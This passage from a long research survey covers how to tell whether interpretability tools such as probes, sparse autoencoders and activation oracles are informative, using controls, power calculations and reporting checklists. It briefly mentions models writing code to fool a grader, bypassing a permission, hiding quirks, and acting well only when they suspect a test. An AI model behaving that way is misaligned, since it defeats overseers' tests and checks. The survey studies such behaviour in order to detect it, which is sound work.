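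However, the auditor did not use its ten examples perfectly. A simple program that combines the predictions of decision trees consistent with the examples by vote reached 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, with no access to the model's internals. The last figure is almost the same as for relevance patching. The program has an unfair advantage because it considers only decision trees and the rule is one, but part of the tools' benefit may come from compensating for the auditor's weaknesses.

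To explain why some tools helped and others did not, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to individual fields in 80 models that decided whether to buy a car. For the logit lens, the identity of the field explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether the model's decision rule used that field explained only another 2%. If "brand" scores higher than "color" whatever the rule, we can learn little about the decision from the scores. For relevance patching, the identity of the field explained 3%, and whether the rule used it explained another 56%. For gradients, the figures were 5% and 19%. This comparison covered only fields with two possible values, such as new or used.

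A gradient measures how the output responds to a field, which is close to what the auditor needs to know, although the gradient can vanish through saturation. The other tools mostly show what the network represents, and it represents all ten fields whether or not they affect the output. SAEs may also have been at a disadvantage because their developers trained them on the original Gemma model rather than on the 720 modified ones. An AI agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve on these results and gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

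### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Planted rules are artificial, so researchers at Anthropic and its fellows program tested tools on behavior that arises by itself. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, introduced CHIVE, an automated procedure that works as follows:

1. Run a model on 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
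2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behavior.
3. Have the same model edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measure how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
4. Have a judge check how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a program containing the function randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

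For each behavior, Karvonen and colleagues selected up to four of the experiments and wrote a claim for each, stating that the edit changes the behavior. A claim counts as true if the rate of the behavior moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved by at most 15. They then filtered out unclear cases, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this once with the transcript alone and once with each of three tools:

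- **An activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- **A natural-language autoencoder (NLA)** describes an activation in ordinary sentences.
- **An SAE** lists the most active latents with their descriptions.

The table gives the AUROC for Opus 4.8 and for two other models in the same role:

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
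|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for all 4,433 unfiltered claims. Changing the number of tool calls, changing the amount of output, and letting another model work overnight on better prompts did not help either.

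This null result would mean little if no predictor could beat the transcript reader. The same study includes a partial positive control. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would affect its own behavior, and on new, unfiltered claims its AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of Opus 4.8. It was therefore possible to do better than Opus 4.8, at least when predicting that model's behavior. On the filtered claims the difference was within the margin of error, and the study had no such control for Gemma.

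### Why the descriptions added nothing

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four in five of these changes were towards "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two shifts roughly cancelled out.

An NLA's descriptions usually mention both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never state that one causes the other. In a sample of 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues found the cause stated explicitly for only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These clues were informative on their own, predicting whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.60. But adding them to the transcript reader's prediction improved its AUROC by just 0.001, because nearly all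 the information in them was already in the transcript.

Sometimes a description was misleading. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behavior. The transcript reader noticed the default setting and gave the right answer a probability of 0.56. The NLA described Gemma as listing famous streamers, of whom xqc is one, and the probability fell to 0.32.

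### Where the tools may still help

The same kinds of tools have worked in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and an auditor tries to discover it. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for example, a tool may show that the word is active in a conversation where nobody has mentioned it. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the success to such anomalies. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which part matters. The rules in *Pando* pose the same difficulty, which would explain why SAEs failed there too, even though researchers had trained the rules into the models. CHIVE did not test gradients, so it leaves open whether they would help with natural behavior.

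Another common argument for these tools is that they suggest hypotheses people can test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behavior, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. In every case, the cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases is a small sample, but few other public examples existed.

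In a blog post of the same name, Karvonen and colleagues explain why they still think the tools could be valuable. Most behavior in CHIVE is simple, such as a coding mistake. Anthropic uses the tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, to study behavior such as writing code to fool a grader. A model may represent such a plan more clearly than it would a simple mistake. In the system cards, Anthropic also often investigates what a model believed, such as whether it thought bypassing a permission was legitimate, rather than what it would have done under other conditions.

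The second argument is weaker than it looks, as the post acknowledges. The model's belief that a bypass was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have done it without that belief, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that readers should treat causal claims based on these tools alone as suggestive evidence.

In a commentary posted with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls CHIVE a fair test that lowered their opinion of the tools. But it did not test the strongest case for them, which is answering questions that nobody can settle by editing the prompt. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it suspects a test, and it is very hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model could kill a person. There would then be no alternative to a tool that reads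 the suspicion from the activations.

CHIVE cannot show whether the tools are reliable in such cases, because its answers come from edited prompts. Anyone who uses a tool in these cases can still record what a reader concludes from the transcript alone. According to the blog post, most case studies in system cards lack this comparison, so it is generally impossible to tell how much of their evidence came from the tools.

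## How can a pipeline detect that a tool has become uninformative?

A pipeline can detect an uninformative tool by running it on cases with known answers. The hard part is choosing cases that resemble the real one closely enough. Reblitz-Richardson works through several such checks in a September 2026 calibration paper.

### A positive control below the random baseline

The central case is the OLMo-3 test, which scores each direction by the length of its projection onto the space spanned by three moral directions. The score is 1 if the direction lies entirely within that space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse, the positive controls scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while 5% of random directions scored above 0.557.

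Random directions scored so high because the activations at the decision token vary along very few directions. The participation ratio (PR) measures how many. If λᵢ is the variance of the activations along their i-th principal direction, then

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Activations that vary equally along ten directions have a participation ratio (PR) of 10. If the variances along three directions are 98, 1 and 1, the PR is 1.04, because almost all the variation lies along one of them.

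When activations vary equally in D dimensions, a random direction typically scores √(3/D) against a three-dimensional space. For D = 4,096 that is 0.03, so a control score of 0.40 would stand out. But at OLMo-3's decision token the participation ratio (PR), which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively vary in, was only 14.7, and √(3/14.7) = 0.45. The moral directions, which served as the control and scored 0.40, did no better than random ones. A low score for the refusal direction therefore could not show that it was absent.

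All four models in the study had a similar bottleneck, with a PR between 8.6 and 14.7 at the decision token. In the three models where Reblitz-Richardson also measured the PR for the text of the request, it was between 27 and 97. A low PR suggests that the test may be uninformative but doesn't prove it. GPT-OSS-20B had a PR of 9.4 at its decision token, yet its moral directions scored 0.53 against a random threshold of 0.48, so the test could still discriminate somewhat there.

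### A random baseline near its ceiling

The random baseline can also fail because of a few very large activations. To make the comparison fair, Reblitz-Richardson draws random directions that match the spread of the real activations. If one entry of the activation vector has most of the variance, nearly all of these directions point along it, and any space that includes part of that entry captures them. The threshold in the table is the score that 5% of random directions exceed:

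| Model | Variance in the largest entry | Random threshold | PR before standardization | PR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 0.92 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.36 | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |

On Qwen, even a direction with a score of 0.90 would look ordinary. The fix is to standardize the activations, dividing each entry by its standard deviation so that no entry dominates. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on OLMo-3, which has no dominant entry, and reached the same conclusion with and without standardizing.

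Standardization can't repair a genuine bottleneck. At OLMo-3's decision token, it lowered the random threshold only from 0.557 to 0.52. Its results can also conflict with those of other repairs. In one test, the refusal direction scored 0.20 after standardization, above its controls at 0.10. When Reblitz-Richardson instead removed the largest entries, the direction scored 0.21, well below its controls at 0.45 to 0.55. In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson recommends measuring at another position or changing the prompt format.

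### An erratic measure

A saturated outcome can produce erratic numbers as well as constant ones. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between matched requests and measured the change in a model's internal refusal score. The score fell by 0.083 on OLMo-3. On Llama-3.1, the median change was +0.029 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the sign varied from pair to pair.

This happened because Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, which left the refusal score little room to move. The patching was not at fault, since the same patches changed Llama's moral judgments consistently. The confidence interval for the ratio Reblitz-Richardson wanted to estimate ran from −2.3 to 4.9, and a calculation from saved data showed that no practical number of pairs would narrow it enough.

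All this evidence comes from one research program on four models, and each fault appeared in only one or two of them. The companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), reports that refusal tracks harm in two of the models and broader moral content in a third, with an indeterminate result for the fourth. The calibration paper describes only the faults that someone caught, so it can't estimate how many the checks missed.

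### A procedure in seven steps

These cases, together with the controls for other tools, suggest the following order of work:

1. **State the question and the smallest effect that matters.** "Does the model represent deception?" is too vague. "Can a probe separate these deceptive and honest transcripts with an AUROC of at least 0.60?" has an answer.
2. **Run graded positive controls at the same position and on the same kind of data.** For a deception probe, these could be blatant lies, subtle lies and misleading omissions. The weakest control that the probe detects shows how sensitive it is. Planting a weakness in a classifier, or starting an algorithm at the known answer, serves the same purpose.
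3. **Run negative controls.** Depending on the claim, these include shuffled labels, random networks and a predictor that sees only the input text.
4. **Compute power before the experiment.** For a linear probe, Hai and Li's threshold gives the number of texts. If no affordable sample is large enough, change the tool or the outcome.
5. **Vary a setting that should change the answer.** A reading that stays the same when the signal gets stronger is suspect.
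6. **Compare with a method that fails under different conditions.** An ablation can complement a probe, for example, because saturation affects the ablation but not the probe's training data.
7. **Allow three verdicts.** Report the effect as present if the reading exceeds the negative controls. Report that an effect of the stated size is absent only if the tool detected controls of that size and the test had enough power to rule it out. Otherwise, report "inconclusive".

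The negative control must match the claim. *What Would Falsify It?* studied models that followed a hint naming a wrong answer, and tested whether their later explanations drew on the hint. In one model, changing activations along a direction fitted to the hint had a much larger effect than changing them along a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which answer the hint named, and the random direction alone would not have shown this.

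Varying a setting can overturn a result. Reblitz-Richardson used patches to compare how easily harmful and harmless content shifted Llama's refusals. At layer 16, the asymmetry was +0.82, which suggested that the refusals were hard to reverse, but at layer 12 it was −0.28. By layer 16, Llama's computation had already determined whether it would refuse, so patches there came too late to change the outcome.

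But a reading that stays stable when an irrelevant setting changes can still be uninformative. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) examined two ways of ranking attribution methods, both of which change an image's pixels and measure the effect on a classifier. Deletion starts by replacing the pixels that a method marks as most important, while insertion starts with a blank or distorted image and adds those pixels first. The deletion ranking changed with the kind of replacement pixels, and the insertion ranking was much more stable. But insertion earned 80% of its score on images unlike those the classifier had learned from, so it was stable partly because it rewarded methods for quickly making the image look more natural.

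A second method can directly check the first only if both measure the same thing. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two attribution methods explain the same output, use comparable baselines and have small approximation errors before treating a disagreement as meaningful. Probes and ablations measure different things, so the result of one can limit what we conclude from the other. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 whose ablation did not change behavior. The direction that scored 0.632 had clearly beaten shuffled labels, so it contained information about the label, but the ablation gave no evidence that the model used it.

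### A probe audit, step by step

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a language model represents the option it rejects. Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small network of one-way paths and chose between two first moves. Sion then used a probe on the activation just before the answer to try to identify a state on the path the model did not choose.

The first experiment had a large enough sample, with 293 pairs of networks against a planned minimum of 180. The probe got both members of a pair right 2.0% of the time, while guessing would give about 2.8%. Sion discovered only afterwards that this probe could not reliably identify even states printed in the prompt.

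Sion changed the probe and found another problem. In these networks, only two states lay at the relevant depth, one on each path. A control that identified the chosen state and returned the other one was right on 81.8% of pairs, while the probe was right on 68.8%. The probe could therefore have succeeded without any information specific to the rejected path.

A redesigned experiment, described in the November 2026 paper, fits the seven steps better.

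The rejected path now splits into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. In a paired network, the continuations swap outcomes while the chosen path and all the labels stay the same. The question is whether the probe can identify which continuation leads to the reward. Chance accuracy is 50%, and we assume that the smallest accuracy of interest is 60%.

As a positive control, the probe had to identify a state on the chosen path from among twelve candidates with at least 80% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 39.9%. Its accuracy on the rejected path was 47.9%, which would have looked like a clean null result, but Sion classed it as inconclusive because the control had failed. The control failed partly because Sion had chosen the layer by its performance on the target question, which was at chance at every layer. Sion then raised the number of network families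 from 400 to 1,000 and chose the layer by its performance on the positive control. On new families, accuracy reached 88.6% on this control and 75.6% on a harder one, which required identifying the continuation of the chosen path.

**Negative controls.** Sion had planned to count a pair as a success when both answers were right, and to compare the success rate with 25%. But a decoder that always gives the two networks opposite answers, assigned at random, gets both right half the time. In a simulation of such decoders, the planned rule gave a false positive every time. Sion therefore compared accuracy on individual networks with 50%, which reduced the false-positive rate to about 2%.

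The final accuracy on the rejected path was 52.1%, with a 95% interval from 48.0% to 55.7%. A rough calculation from this interval gives the test 80% power to detect a true accuracy of about 55.5%, so it could have detected the 60% accuracy that was supposed to matter, but probably not 52%.

A pipeline can vary a setting and check whether the tool's results change. When the rules that differed between paired networks were placed before the candidate states in the prompt, the probe's accuracy rose to 70.3%. The probe could thus read the target when the candidates' representations could contain information about it.

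Sion did not intervene on the activations to test the rejected path. Patching an activation from one paired network into the other could show whether that activation affects the model's choice, although the probe might still miss information the model uses.

The result is evidence against an effect large enough to give 60% accuracy or more, but only for this probe, layer and position. It is inconclusive about an effect that would give 52% accuracy. Sion estimated that a follow-up with 600 families would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect that small, and did not run it. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance would require about 1,900 families.

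### How the checks can fail

A positive control may be easier than the target. This applies to Sion's twelve-candidate control, which concerns a path the model took. In a later control that was closer to the target, the probe reached 71.2% when continuations of the chosen path swapped roles and the candidates' representations stayed the same. However, that control included only 26 families, and Sion selected it after seeing the data.

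Checks also need their own controls. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined sparse autoencoder latents that were unusually active on a particular word. For 45% of the latents, ablation harmed predictions of the latent's word more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The remaining 55% might have been mislabeled, or the ablation test might have missed their effects.

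To find out, the researchers used gradients to calculate directions that should influence the word's probability, then applied the test to them. In two of the four settings, the test detected 90% of these directions. In the other two, ablating the directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the failures were hard to interpret. The 90% may be too optimistic for ordinary latents, because the researchers chose these directions for their influence on the word. When they activated latents instead of removing them, 65% had the expected effect.

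A study can pass its controls and still have far too little power to detect a real effect. In the physiological analysis in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (August 2026), the control was to predict the order of the trials from each person's brain recordings, and it worked for 29 of 31 listeners. But the analysis had only a 10% to 13% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40 between the recordings and a listener's ratings of music. Reaching 80% power would have taken 314 trials per person instead of about 30.

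The figure of 314 comes from effects planted in simulated data, and natural effects may behave differently. The simulation also assumed linear relationships that stay constant over time, which makes detection easier. In a separate dataset, reaching 80% power to detect a person's response to a tone took 57 observations for the brain response and 233 for the heart rate response. The three figures concern different effects, so none can be assumed to hold for a new question.

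A badly designed control can lead researchers to reject a working tool. In the same study, a check for the brain's response to the start of a sound failed at first because it covered only the first 300 milliseconds, and the response peaked at 452. The researchers would have discarded a valid dataset if they had followed their original rule. Adding checks also increases the chance of a false alarm. If seven independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of the time, about 30% of valid experiments will fail at least one.

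Compute is often a minor cost. Sion's two recordings of 4,800 prompts for the first experiment cost $0.58 and $0.75 in cloud compute. These figures exclude the work of redesigning the networks, labelling controls and setting data aside. Retraining a large model for each control would be far more expensive, so a pipeline should run the cheapest checks first.

### Using the third verdict

A model can answer "inconclusive" even when the evidence supports a clear verdict. *VERITAS* (2026) tested AI agents that analyze medical images and judge hypotheses about them. On hypotheses with deliberately inadequate samples, a frontier model gave the right verdict 98% of the time. On false hypotheses that reversed the true direction of an effect, it was right only 59% of the time because it answered "inconclusive" more often than open-weight models, which were right 80% of the time. A pipeline should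 therefore set the conditions for each verdict in advance and test them on cases where the correct answer is a clear no.

The verdict is also more useful when it comes with a reason. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) reports one analysis as "not evaluable" because the data could not support the planned statistic. A positive control showed that the procedure could detect an effect when its conditions were met, so the remedy was different data rather than a different tool. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) reports a null result after ruling out two technical faults, but states that nobody ran a positive control, so readers know which check is missing. When the problem is low statistical power, the report can give the smallest difference the test could have detected. *Outcome Monitors* does this for six control comparisons, where that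 difference was about 17 to 23 percentage points.

### Published checklists

Several recent papers propose reporting rules, with different emphases:

| Source | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | Positive and random controls at the position measured, the smallest detectable effect, and the layer relative to the model's decision |
| Sarpong and Commey | Ten items for attribution, including the output explained, the baseline, approximation error, sanity checks and known failure modes |
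| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Comparisons with randomized networks or labels, uncertainty, and the scope of the claim |
| *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* | Thresholds, data and code, negative controls, and tests on networks with known mechanisms |
| Lin and Liu | Whether a claim is causal, the assumptions behind it, a test of at least one, and what changes if they fail |

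Sarpong and Commey's list would help another researcher reproduce a heat map, but its ten items include neither a positive control nor a power calculation. A study could satisfy all ten and still report an uninformative zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* focuses on false discoveries, for which randomized comparisons are the natural check. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) comes closer to a positive control by requiring methods to recover a known mechanism, where one exists, before researchers apply them to an unfamiliar model. However, an artificial network with a known mechanism may be much easier to analyze than a language model, so a method that works on the first could still fail on the second.

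It is hard to tell how often researchers already follow such rules. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a test that could have falsified its causal assumptions, although three had partial checks. They also report that none of 30 papers had a section on those assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have known what sections the papers contained. Lin and Liu chose both samples deliberately rather than at random. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also criticizes missing baselines and selective examples, and calls for standard evaluation protocols. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) automates part of the checking by using AI evaluators to assess, for example, whether a project's conclusions match its results.

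### Do checks change conclusions?

The clearest evidence comes from *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), which compares probes with predictors that see only simple features of the input. Garg calls the simple predictor's score the floor, the best score possible from the full input the ceiling, and the gap between them the headroom. If the headroom is close to zero, even a perfect probe can't show that the network computed anything beyond what the simple features reveal.

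Garg applied this check to four published studies. The table gives accuracy, except for New York City, where it gives the share of variance explained:

| What the probe predicted | Probe | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places in New York City, Llama-2-70B | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Black, white or empty squares in Othello, linear probe | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Current player's, opponent's or empty squares, linear probe | 0.99 | 0.81 |
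| A user's age, gender, education or economic status | 0.94–0.98 | 0.92–0.98 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.97 | 0.49 |

The check removed most of the evidence that the network represents a map of New York City, because place names often contain borough names and numbers. The user-attribute probes did little better than a classifier that read the conversation. The evidence held up for representations of truth across different kinds of statements and of the Othello board from the current player's point of view. A probe's failure to beat the floor does not prove that the network lacks the information, since a network can represent something that is also obvious from the text.

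Headroom can also explain a falling score. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on noisier data. A probe's score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the noisier data contained less information. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it. The network still represented a similar share of the available information, although the lower score alone would suggest that it represented the quantity less well.

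Controls also changed one of Reblitz-Richardson's conclusions. In an early test, pushing Llama's activations along a harm direction reversed 23% of its replies. A later test also used random directions of the same length. Many of the random directions reversed replies, while the harm direction reversed none, so the number of reversed replies was not specific evidence about harm.

These examples show that individual checks can overturn results, but not that adopting a checklist makes a research program more reliable. Reblitz-Richardson also published a 7- to 15-fold difference in fragility between a network's early and late layers. Correcting for the size of the activations reduced the difference to about twofold. A fresh reading of the records after publication uncovered the error, and Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that the written checklist would have caught it.
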